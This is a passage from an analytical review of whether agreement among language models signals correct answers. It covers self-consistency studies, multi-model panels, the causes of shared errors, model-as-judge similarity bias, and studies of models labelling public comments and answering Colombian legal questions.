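Ding measured the link between agreement and correctness with a rank correlation, which would be 1 if greater agreement always went with a correct majority answer and 0 if there were no link. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, so agreement carried some information in every setting. The link was stronger on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38), as one would expect, since each AIME question has 999 possible wrong answers and each GPQA question has three.

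On GPQA, the link between self-agreement and accuracy was weakest for the largest model, GPT-4.1. An average of 89% of its runs gave the same answer, against 82% for GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions, but its majority answer was right slightly less often (48%, against 52%). GPT-4.1 was wrong in 48% of its high-agreement cases. On 28% of the questions, it was confidently wrong for every student who tried them, even though the students had written their own prompts.

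The order of the options accounts for some of this agreement. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though the sample is too small to estimate the drop precisely. The model's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions.

The study has several weaknesses. The GPT-4.1 models date from April 2025, and the study did not record model versions. A repeat test partly made up for this, but it covered only 48 questions, with 20 runs each. GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than the mini model did, and both were right 48% of the time, but the test was too small to confirm that GPT-4.1's self-agreement was a poorer guide to the truth. The participants may also have shared code, and a few of the GPQA questions seem to have faulty answer keys.

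Ding then tested three newer Claude models on the 48 questions. When at least 80% of a model's runs agreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36%. Each model ran only ten times per question, so the difference is uncertain. Sonnet and GPT-4.1 were both wrong on 14 of the 46 questions that could be compared, and they gave the same wrong answer to 10 of those. GPT-4.1 and the three Claude models were all wrong on six of the 46, or 13%.

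### Tests in which comparing models helped

*Probabilistic Consensus through Ensemble Validation* (Naik, 2024) reports the most favourable result, which is also one of the oldest. Naik used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 78 multiple-choice questions, with answers, for India's civil service examination. Some were about government itself, such as who heads the Cabinet Secretariat. Experts judged 57 of the 78 items (73.1%) correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B then answered the questions separately, and an item passed only if all three agreed. Of the 45 items that passed, 43 (95.6%) were correct.

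Naik's table of outcomes seems to have two labels reversed. It lists 19 correct items that the panel rejected and 14 wrong ones that it caught, but this would make 62 correct items instead of 57. Switching the labels makes the table fit the paper's other figures. The panel then caught 19 of the 21 wrong items and rejected 14 of the 57 correct ones.

The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the 95.6% figure runs from 85.2% to 98.8%. Two models did almost as well as three (93.9%), while accepting items on which any two of the three agreed gave 86.9%. Claude wrote the questions and was also on the panel, so only two of the three checks came from other models. Kappa values between the models ranged from 0.76 to 0.83, but kappa also counts agreement on right answers, so it can't show how independent their mistakes were. Naik nevertheless takes these values as a sign that the models were independent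 enough to catch errors.

A later study, *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (Till, Smeaton and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a mixed panel does better than repeated runs of one model. The researchers formed teams from 15 models in families such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma, and tested them on 11 sets of questions, one of them on jurisprudence. For each question, they collected about 40 answers from a team, divided equally among its members, and compared them with the same number from each member alone. They chose the answer by majority vote and used semantic entropy to measure how uncertain it was.

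Till and colleagues focused on 586 teams whose members were all fairly strong and about equally good. Of these, 92% were more accurate than their best member, by an average of 1.33%. A team whose best member is right 75% of the time, for instance, would be right about 76% of the time. The gain over a team's median member was 3.70%, which is the more useful figure for someone who doesn't know beforehand which model is best on the subject.

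The teams' semantic entropy also separated right answers from wrong ones better, by 1.84% over the best member and 5.63% over the median. Till and colleagues suggest that strong models tend to repeat the same mistake from run to run, so only a different model will expose it. The results are fairly good evidence for mixing models, though the 586 teams are far from 586 separate tests because they all draw on the same 15 models.

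*Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) also reports that voting improved accuracy on arithmetic and on questions about clinical data included in the prompt. In both cases, the models had what they needed to work out the answer, so their errors were more likely to be slips than gaps in knowledge. Slips vary from one output to another, but an error caused by a gap in knowledge may recur across outputs.

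### How often do current models disagree?

A check based on agreement needs models that sometimes disagree, and recent ones often do. In July 2026, Lenz Research's *Beyond Benchmarks* compared the verdicts of five models with web search: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. They rated 1,000 recent claims, submitted by users to Lenz's fact-checking platform, as "true", "mostly true", "mixed", "mostly false" or "false". Lenz got five usable verdicts on 997 of the claims, with Claude Opus 4.8 replacing Fable 5 on 142 of them.

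The models disagreed on 63% of the claims, usually by only one step, such as between "true" and "mostly true". On 23% of all claims, at least two models were two or more steps apart, and on 3% one model chose "true" and another "false". Results were similar for the 62 legal claims and the 173 political ones. The models disagreed on 65% of the legal claims and 66% of the political ones, and differed by at least two steps on 29% and 25% respectively. There are too few legal claims to show whether law is harder than other subjects.

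Lenz Research argues that the disagreements put a lower limit on error. If exactly one of the five verdicts is right for each claim, at least one model must be wrong whenever they differ. Counting the dissenting verdicts gives at least 1,130 wrong verdicts out of 4,985. But many of the disagreements may be over whether a claim is "true" or "mostly true", and a reasonable person might accept either.

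The models all gave the same verdict on 365 claims. Nobody has established the right verdicts, so we don't know how many of the 365 are shared errors. The models might also have relied on the same web pages. Lenz tried to exclude its own site, but ten of the 5,000 answers still cited its published verdict on the claim being judged. Lenz also isn't neutral, since a fact-checking company benefits if people think one model's answer isn't enough.

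### Why do the results conflict?

Under a voting rule like those that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested, the panel has to answer every question, so a shared error always becomes the panel's answer, and a split vote can still produce a wrong one. Naik's panel, by contrast, could reject items. It rejected 33 of 78, so its 95.6% figure covers only the 45 it accepted. Someone who can refer doubtful claims to a human reviewer can also let the panel reject items.

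We can put Ding's results in the same form by looking only at questions where at least 80% of the runs agreed. The table shows how much higher the share of right answers was when the runs agreed. The last column gives the corresponding likelihood ratio, calculated from the published percentages.

| Panel and questions | Right overall | Right when outputs agreed | Likelihood ratio of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
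| Naik: three models, exam items | 73% | 96% | 7.9 |
| Ding: Claude Sonnet 4.6, 10 runs, GPQA | 63% | 80% | 2.3 |
| Ding: GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, 50 runs, GPQA | 58% | 72% | 1.9 |
| Ding: Claude Opus 4.7, 10 runs, GPQA | 58% | 64% | 1.3 |
| Ding: GPT-4.1, 50 runs, GPQA | 48% | 52% | 1.2 |

Agreement would raise a reader's confidence from 50% to 89% with a ratio of 7.9, but only to 54% with a ratio of 1.2. Naik's panel used different models while Ding's used repeated runs, but the type of question may matter just as much. The errors in Naik's items often came from ambiguous dates or wording, which different models interpreted differently. GPQA questions are hard enough that a model may give the same wrong answer every time.

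The studies also use different baselines. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues compare a vote with a single answer, Till and colleagues with many answers from one model, and Chen with the best model in the pool. Till and colleagues found a gain of 1.33% over the best member, which is far too small for the 100-question tests of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues to detect. Mixed panels may well bring a small average benefit, even though those tests found no consistent one.

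The number of possible answers also affects how often models make the same mistake. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4% of questions. When there are only two possible answers, such as yes/no or "supported"/"unsupported", they will give the same wrong answer on all of these. If they choose among the wrong answers at random, they will give the same one on only 1.3% of questions with four options and 0.4% with ten. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, all four models got the same 172 yes/no items wrong, which was 5.7% of the 3,000 items.

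A list of options also makes it more likely that at least one model in a large pool will be right by luck. Bradley found only 160 of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, about 1.3%, that all 37 models in his comparison got wrong. When Chen gave models the GPQA questions without options, there was a higher rate of shared failure than with them: for 12.7% of the questions, no model gave the right answer. A panel that does well on multiple-choice questions may therefore do worse when it has to supply a date or a report's title from memory.

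Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that a preference for certain answer letters was the strongest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from their overall skill. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern stayed with the letters rather than the content. Most of it came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so a single unusual model can distort the results for a whole panel.

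The program that marks the answers can introduce its own errors. Chen's first version looked for the first letter in each output, so it misjudged models that write long answers and got Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy wrong by 26 percentage points. Marking by hand or with a better program removes this problem.

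## Why do models agree on false claims?

At least seven causes can make models agree on a false claim. Four arise before anyone asks the question: the models learned from the same faulty text, their training ended before a fact changed, one model learned from another's outputs, or training on human preferences pushed them all towards the conventional answer. Three arise in use: a search gives every model the same wrong page, the prompt or an attached document contains the error, or the answer format favours one option. Matching answers don't show which cause is at work, and several may act at once. But when the user changes the question, the sources or the models, the answers should change differently depending on the cause.

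### A mistake in the training text

Competing developers train their models on much of the same public web text, so a false statement repeated on many pages can end up in all the models. The clearest documented case is the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* suggests the phrase originated when software misread a two-column article from 1959 in which "vegetative" stood directly opposite "electron microscopy". ZME Science also mentions two faulty Farsi translations. The phrase later appeared in published papers.

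Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to AI training data. According to Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*, GPT-3 produced the phrase but older models did not. It probably entered the training data through Common Crawl, a free collection of text from billions of websites that many developers use. The researchers also found the phrase in the output of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which come from different companies. No such technique exists, so the two models are very unlikely to have invented the phrase independently.

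An error that models learned from a faulty text should appear only in models trained after that text was published. It should also persist when the user rewords the question and supplies no documents. If a developer has published its training data, a researcher can search that data for the error.

Statistics on shared errors are weaker evidence about the cause. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* found that four models' answers about 300 scripts departed from the expected rates in almost the same directions and amounts. The paper attributes this to web text, on the grounds that the models have practically nothing else in common. But all four answered the same yes/no questions, and a shared leaning towards "yes" could produce part of the pattern.

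*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes/no questions. It suggests overlapping training text, similar preference training and similar architecture as causes. The correlations are weak evidence of similarity between the models, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters pick probabilities unrelated to the events or to each other, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their errors would still correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86.

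Models trained on overlapping text can still make different errors. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined translations by four models from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, and found major errors in 150 passages. Only one model made a major error in 132 of those passages, two models did in 17, three did in one, and all four did in none. The count covers only translations that the study had flagged as unusual, so it may miss some shared errors. It still suggests that models reading a difficult text mostly make errors in different places.

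### A fact that changed after training

If a council changes a registration limit from 60 days to 30, every model whose training text ends before the change will probably still give 60. The models may agree because they learned from sources that were accurate when written but are now out of date. Outdated law is the most obvious form of this problem in governance text.

A user can recognise outdated training text as the cause if the false answer was once true, unlike a misconception. Models with a later training cutoff are also more likely to get the answer right, and supplying the current text should correct all the models at once.

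A later cutoff doesn't guarantee the newer answer, because old pages remain online and may far outnumber pages that give the new limit.

### Training on other models' outputs

A model can learn another model's mistakes by training on its output. Developers can train a model on text or labels from another model deliberately, which is called distillation when the aim is to copy that other model's abilities. Web pages written by models can also enter training text by accident.

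An experiment by Goel, Strüber and colleagues shows how models might come to agree on false claims. They trained stronger models on labels produced by weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. They then looked at test items that the weak model got wrong and the strong model got right when trained on correct labels. When trained on the weak model's labels instead, the strong model got only 71.9% of these items right. Some of the drop is a selection effect, because only items the correctly trained version got right were included. The rest is probably error learned from the weak model. The strong models also gained knowledge from the weak ones, and their overall accuracy rose by 7.4 points from 75.1%.

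This is much harder to show between commercial models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to nearly every question they both missed. That would fit the explanation, but a common base model could also produce the same pattern.

Open models let researchers trace patterns in a model's output to its training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock pattern in machine-written fiction, the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the later-stage training data of one open model. Any other model trained on those stories, or on that model's fiction, could learn the same pattern.

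A quirk that is rare in human writing and shared by only a few models, such as an invented title or an odd turn of phrase, is a sign of copying between models. A copied quirk should appear in the later model only after the earlier one was in use. An error from ordinary web text should be spread more evenly across models.

### Preference training and the typical answer

After the first stage of training, developers usually ask people which of two answers is better and adjust the model to produce the kind they prefer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that people tend to prefer the answer to which a model already assigns a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct. Preference training therefore rewards conventional answers as well as correct ones.

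The best evidence comes from comparing a model before and after this stage. In an experiment by Liu, described in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, training on example answers preserved variety, while a common form of preference training reduced it. After preference training, between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, got answers that all meant the same thing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that the loss of variety isn't inevitable, and that some models are more varied than the human text they are meant to match.

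Narrowing makes repeated runs of one model agree. Different models agree only if they narrow towards the same answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this on requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They studied more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, and collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 requests. They used a sentence encoder to score how similar the responses were, with 1 as the maximum.

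Jiang and colleagues found that responses from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing phone cases. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, though they come from the same developer. The researchers mention shared data and contamination by machine-written text as possible causes but leave the question open.

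Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that *Artificial Hivemind* had no suitable baseline. It compared its similarity scores with those for responses to unrelated requests, which were about 0.1. But any two sensible answers to the same request will resemble each other. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The least similar pairs of models in *Artificial Hivemind* scored barely higher than that.

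Some convergence remains after accounting for the criticism. Pairs of responses in the original study exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs expressing different ideas. In the critics' own test of 15 models, 80.5% of responses to "Write a metaphor about time" used a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody knows how often they would do so in response to this prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but they suspected that language models had written most of them.

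*CreativityNeuro* (2026) offers evidence that doesn't depend on similarity scores. Researchers asked six models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families for words as unrelated to one another as possible. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most common answers in all three families, though nothing in the task favours them.

None of these open-ended tasks has a false answer, so they are most relevant to recommendations, where ten models may all propose a "stakeholder consultation" because it is typical. For factual claims, the harm is that narrowing hides a model's uncertainty. A model that gave 30 days in some runs and 60 in others before preference training may give 60 every time afterward. Ding suggests this as a possible reason why GPT-4.1 agreed with itself so often without being more accurate, but did not test it. Finding that a version of the same model from before preference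 training gives varied answers where the finished model gives one would confirm the explanation.

### Retrieval, prompts and source documents

Models that search the web may all read the same few high-ranking pages. If a letting agency's page wrongly gives the registration limit as 60 days, agreement among three models that rely on it counts as only one piece of evidence. The same is true when they cite different pages that copied the figure from one press release. In Lenz Research's comparison, for example, some answers cited the company's own verdicts.

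To test whether a shared web page caused the false answer, the user can list the pages each model cites, then ask again with search switched off or the suspect page excluded. If the false answer disappears, the page probably caused it, since an error learned in training would probably remain.

A prompt can also introduce the error directly. If the Housing Act's limit isn't 60 days, asking "Since the Housing Act sets the limit at 60 days, what is the fine for not registering?" can lead every model to build on the wrong number. A summary attached to the question can do the same. To test for this, a reviewer can leave out the summary and ask a neutral question, such as "What limit does the Housing Act set?"

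Even unrelated material in a prompt can influence answers. Ali placed five solved examples before each multiple-choice question. When more of the example answers were a given letter, Llama-3-8B chose that letter more often on the new questions, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.47. Qwen2.5-7B did not copy the letters, so models can differ in how much a prompt misleads them.

Models can also misread a correct prompt in the same way. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini Flash models estimated how strongly various factors were related to an outcome. Across 34 estimates, the correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.96 to 0.99, partly because the models confused a factor's simple link with the outcome with its link once other factors are held constant. A memo on holiday lets could easily contain the same confusion. Rents may be higher in districts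 with many lets partly because those districts are central, so the difference in rents is weak evidence of what a cap would do. Removing the discrepancy between the two kinds of link lowered the correlations on the real datasets but not in a randomised test, so it can't be the only cause.

### Answer letters and random seeds

Two models that favour the same letter on multiple-choice questions they can't answer correctly will agree on wrong answers even if they haven't learned the same false claim. Reordering the options tests for this, because a model that has learned a false claim will choose it under its new letter instead of repeating the old letter.

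In a July 2026 study, Ali examined whether patterns in models' errors reveal gaps in knowledge, and looked for other explanations. If several models lack the same fact, the questions that require it should tend to be right or wrong together across the group, so researchers might read such clusters as shared ignorance.

The first part of the study ran one model through a test many times. The information stored in the model is the same in every run, so gaps in it can't explain why a group of questions is all answered correctly in one run and all incorrectly in another. Ali detected no such clusters in 12 sets of runs with separate random draws, but found them in all three sets where the questions in a run shared either a prompt or a random seed, the number that determines the sampler's random draws. With a shared seed, a draw that favours "B" favours it on every question in that run. The model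 then answers the questions whose correct answer is B correctly together, and does worse on the others.

In the second part, 24 models answered 500 questions with the options in four different orders, which let Ali trace the strongest pattern in their errors to the answer letters. When the correct option moved to a new letter, a question's place in the pattern matched that of other questions whose correct answer had the same letter (correlations of 0.60 to 0.64) and hardly matched its own earlier place (−0.06 to 0.16). Llama-3.2-1B, which contributed most to the pattern, answered "A" in 81% of its replies to the original order, so it scored well when the correct answer was A and worse than random guessing otherwise.

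Ali then counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right in all four positions. A model guessing with fixed letter preferences passes this test at most once in 256 questions. The remaining pattern was marginal and depended largely on two pairs of near-identical models (Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini, and Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B).

The study is a good reason to doubt claims of shared ignorance that rest on clusters of right and wrong multiple-choice answers, but it is not evidence that models rarely share false beliefs. Ali's test for clusters checked only whether each answer was right, not which wrong option the model chose, and it often misses small clusters. In simulations, the single-model test detected a group of nine linked questions at most a quarter of the time. The models were also fairly small. A tendency to pick certain answer letters also can't explain why models produce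 the same wrong number when they have no options to choose from.

### Similar models as judges

Shared errors become harder to notice when one model grades another's work. Earlier research found that model judges favour their own outputs, so evaluators often use a different model as the judge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues tested whether this precaution is enough.

They first needed a measure of similarity that doesn't simply rise with accuracy. Their measure, CAPA, uses the probability each model gives to each option. If one model gives two options 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.5 each, random draws from the two models would match with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, c_obs. The measure then corrects for the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, c_exp:

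CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.7 on four-option questions. By chance, they would agree on the correct option 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and on the same wrong option 0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3 = 3% of the time, so the expected agreement, c_exp, is 0.52. If the observed agreement, c_obs, is 0.64, CAPA is 0.12/0.48 = 0.25. A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more than independent models would. Unlike error consistency, CAPA treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

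Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this reflects accuracy, since the more accurate models also tended to resemble the judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, at 51% against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

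Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models' answers, so a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge model had made the same mistake. As a result, judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, and underrated models more accurate than themselves. This can happen even if judges don't prefer a familiar style, though such a preference may add to the effect when they read free text.

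Goel, Strüber and colleagues also compared 130 models from different developers and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which fits the idea that later training narrows the range of answers. Switching to a different architecture did not seem enough to prevent it. These are correlations among models available by early 2025. To prove that similarity causes the bias in judging, researchers would have to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

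### Which causes can a user remove?

Users fully control the prompt and the documents they supply with it, and partly control retrieval. Asking a neutral question, replacing a summary with the original act and changing the search results all take a few minutes. Users can also reorder the answers if they use a fixed list, and give each answer its own seed if they run a model on their own computer. They can't change a model's training cutoff, but they can make up for it by supplying the current law.

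Only developers can take a misconception out of the training text, stop training on other models' outputs or change how preference training works. People who run open models can at least adjust the models' internal weights. *CreativityNeuro* did this, and the share of words that were among each model's ten most-used fell from 25.5% by about 10 percentage points.

Users can partly counteract the narrowing of answers by rewording the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models with five rewordings of their metaphor request, such as asking for an original metaphor that avoids clichés. All five usually increased the measured variety. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. For a factual claim, more variety isn't necessarily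 an improvement, because a model told to avoid the obvious answer may avoid the correct one.

If the user changes the prompt, the documents and the search results and every model still answers "60 days", the error probably comes from training. Adding models with similar training is then unlikely to expose it, but checking the text of the act will.

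## What do agreement and disagreement mean in legal and policy analysis?

Few studies have compared several models on governance text, and most of those ask the models to classify it rather than write it. Models agree well on broad questions, such as whether a public comment supports a proposed rule, and much less on finer ones, such as which argument matters most to the commenter. Many of their disagreements are about texts that people also read differently. But models can also agree with each other far more than they agree with people, so a unanimous answer can make an open question look settled.

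### Four models read 1,260 public comments

When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it invites public comments. The comments and the agency's responses form the record that must support the final rule, so a model that sorts the comments influences which arguments officials notice. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) compared four models on 1,260 comments about what shops must stock if they accept SNAP, the federal food-assistance benefit.

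The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium. Each model first classified a comment as supporting or opposing the rule and generated a one- or two-word label for the comment's main argument, under five wordings of the prompt. Each model then chose the argument from a rubric of 17 categories, such as "Perishability" and "Free Market", in ten runs. Researchers published the rubric in 2018 after reading a sample of the same comments.

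Najera and colleagues labelled 150 comments themselves as an answer key. The models got the stance right 93% to 96% of the time with their own labels and 91% to 93% with the rubric. Anyone who tested only the stance would have concluded that the four models were interchangeable. The table compares each model's most frequent answer for every comment.

| The four models gave | With their own labels | With the expert rubric |
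|---|---|---|
| The same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Different stances | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The 1.4% figure overstates how much the models disagreed about meaning. One comment in the "three or four themes" group got labels such as "Reduced Access", "Access Exception", "Access" and "Food Access", and all four models marked it as opposed to the rule. Most readers would call that near-agreement. The percentages also depend heavily on a few texts, because 475 of the 1,260 comments are near-copies of nine campaign letters.

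The choice of model affected the labels more than the prompt's wording did. The average Jaccard overlap between label lists was 0.13 for one model with two different prompts and 0.03 for two different models. Both figures are low partly because different wordings of the same theme count as different labels.

### Does a rubric settle the disagreement or hide it?

Najera and colleagues argue that the rubric suppresses disagreement without resolving it. A comment may make several arguments, but the rubric prompt requires the model to choose the primary one. The models then agree more often because they have fewer labels to choose from, even though the comment's arguments have not changed.

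A convenience-store worker commented that many customers don't use SNAP and that fresh food would spoil if stores had to stock it. When the models chose their own labels, GPT-5.4 called this "small store burden", Gemini called it "Inventory waste", and the other two called it "small business impact". The rubric has separate categories for costs to business and perishability, and either would be defensible. An official who sees only a tally of main arguments will miss one of these two concerns.

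If the rubric had resolved the disagreement, the labels on which all four models agreed should match a careful reader's choice. Over all the checked comments, Gemini matched the answer key's theme 70% of the time, GPT-5.4 63%, Llama 55% and Mistral 41%. Najera and colleagues don't give the accuracy for the comments on which all four agreed, and these overall figures barely constrain it. Together, the four models averaged 2.29 correct labels per comment, and at most three can be right when they disagree. If the 150 checked comments were typical of the whole set, the unanimous labels could have been right anywhere from about 16% to 100% of the time.

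A more direct test would check whether the models' free labels differed in meaning on the 377 comments where the models agreed under the rubric. Nobody has reported that comparison.

Some of the remaining disagreement is probably error. Gemini and Mistral must have chosen different themes on at least 29% of the checked comments, because their accuracies differ by that much. Either Mistral often misapplied the rubric, or the key records one reasonable reading among several. Najera and colleagues score themes against a single key, which is awkward because they also argue that no single way of organising the comments is correct.

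The rubric may have created some disagreements. It has separate categories for "Food access", "Access to Healthy Food", "Nutrition", "Health" and the relationship between nutrition and health. In one short comment, the commenter asked for more fruit and vegetables in "food deserts". With free labels, all four models gave some version of "food access" or "healthy food access", but under the rubric they split into two groups. Disagreement about stance also rose, from 80 comments to 110. Each rubric category belongs to one side, so a model that picks an "oppose" argument for a mixed comment has to mark the whole comment as opposed.

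The claim that the rubric suppresses disagreement is plausible but unproven. Fixed categories discard the secondary arguments in a mixed comment, but they also remove differences that were only in wording.

### Relabelling after seeing other answers

Najera and colleagues also tested what happens when labellers see each other's work. They chose 40 comments, ten from each row of the rubric column in the table above. The four models and one human annotator labelled them separately in their own words. Each model then saw all four models' labels and could keep its own, adopt another or write a new one. The annotator had the same three options after seeing the models' labels from both rounds, with supporting quotations.

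GPT-5.4 and Gemini each changed 9 of their 40 labels, always to one that another labeller had already proposed. Mistral and Llama each changed 17, and 6 of Mistral's changes and 12 of Llama's were to labels that no one had proposed. The annotator changed the most labels, 21. Of these changes, 12 matched a label that one of the models had proposed in the first round, and 9 were new.

Seeing other answers didn't reliably produce agreement. On the comment about food deserts, the number of distinct framings rose from two to four. In another case, the models' output improved the annotator's reading without settling it. A model had quoted a passage that made the label "Proposal improves health of less-affluent people" look too narrow, so the annotator changed it to "Proposal improves population health outcomes".

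The counts are fragile because someone has to decide which labels mean the same thing. The team merged a program's 52 groups into 34 by hand, which cut Llama's new ideas from 20 to 12. The models also ran at temperature 1, and no model relabelled the comments without seeing the others' answers, so random variation may explain some of the changes. There was only one annotator, so we can't know how much two people would have differed.

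One case suggests a more serious conflict than a difference in framing. A trainee dietitian in rural Wisconsin wrote a letter about families who use SNAP at small local shops. Gemini labelled it "Improves participant nutrition", while the annotator twice wrote "Rule changes accelerate food insecurity". These labels imply opposite effects of the rule, and we can't tell whether Gemini or the annotator misread the letter without reading it in full.

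### Fifteen models on Colombian law

When questions have agreed answers, researchers can count the errors that models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions written by law students and the project's legal team and reviewed by experts. The models could not search the web. The paper compares their errors on the 305 multiple-choice questions, which have four options each.

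The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 models reached 84.3%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best on Colombian law. But in their results, the vote also beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average model by almost ten percentage points, even though the votes of Gemini and Command R, a 2024 model with 57.7% accuracy, counted equally.

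When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This may not measure the same thing as the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on Stanford's four-option questions. If the 87% is the share of failing models that picked the most popular wrong option, as the wording suggests, a question that only one model missed would count as 100%, and two models guessing at random among three wrong options would average 67%. The errors are still clearly correlated, but less strongly than the 87% suggests.

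At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take to mean that the group collectively "knows" the answer. The models weren't guessing on most questions, but this figure is very weak evidence of collective knowledge. If 15 programs each picked one of four options at random, at least one would be right 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7% of the time.

The results look better if the panel may decline to answer. All 15 models were right on 95 of the 305 questions, and all were wrong on 5. Someone who accepted only unanimous answers would accept between 95 and 100 answers, at least 95% of them correct. A lawyer would have to deal with the other two-thirds of the questions.

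Manrique and colleagues looked at why every model missed those five questions. For two of them, the right option was a combination such as "both" or "none". Another was about an administrative resolution that the prompt didn't include, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a disputed doctrine about when the criminal law begins to protect life. So in three of the five, the question itself caused much of the difficulty. One of the ten hardest questions also had a contradictory option, "thirty percent (10%)".

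People who consult a model about the law usually want a written answer, and the models did much worse at writing one. On the 737 questions that required a written answer, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for correctness. Only about half of the laws and rulings the models cited were right, and the rest were the wrong source or did not exist. The study did not compare errors across models on these questions, so the unanimity result shouldn't be extended to them.

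### Disagreement as a sign of ambiguous text

Models may disagree about a comment or a clause because the text, or the instruction for classifying it, allows more than one answer. The best evidence for this comes from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026). The three researchers, all doctoral students, took 14 published studies in political science, drew 100 texts from each, and had 13 models classify every text as belonging to a category or not. They also classified the texts themselves, using the same instructions and without discussing difficult cases.

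Their own agreement gives a human baseline. The table shows the five tasks closest to policy coding.

| What the coders looked for | Average agreement between two people | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 93% | 0.75 |
| Fiscal policy | 88% | 0.73 |
| Gun control | 72% | 0.41 |
| Allocation of funds | 85% | 0.38 |
| Enforcement of smoking bans | 70% | 0.22 |

A model that matched one of these coders on 70% of the texts about smoking bans would do as well as a second coder. The coders had no training or practice round, so an experienced team would probably agree more. The SNAP rubric has no such baseline, so it is hard to judge whether Gemini's 70% on themes is poor or about as good as a person could do with 17 overlapping categories.

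Models agreed more with people on tasks where people agreed more with each other. On the seven tasks that people found easier to code consistently, the average alpha was 0.61 between people and 0.47 to 0.64 between people and each model, excluding Mistral 7B, the oldest and weakest model. On the other seven, it was 0.28 between people and 0.29 to 0.44 between people and models.

The same pattern held for individual texts. Nakamura and colleagues set one person aside, checked whether the other two agreed, and then compared each model with the person set aside. On the easier tasks, models matched that person about 89% of the time when the other two agreed and 66% when they didn't. Because there were only two possible labels, the person set aside always agreed with one of the other two. The 66% is therefore how often models matched the human majority on a split text, compared with 50% for random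 guessing.

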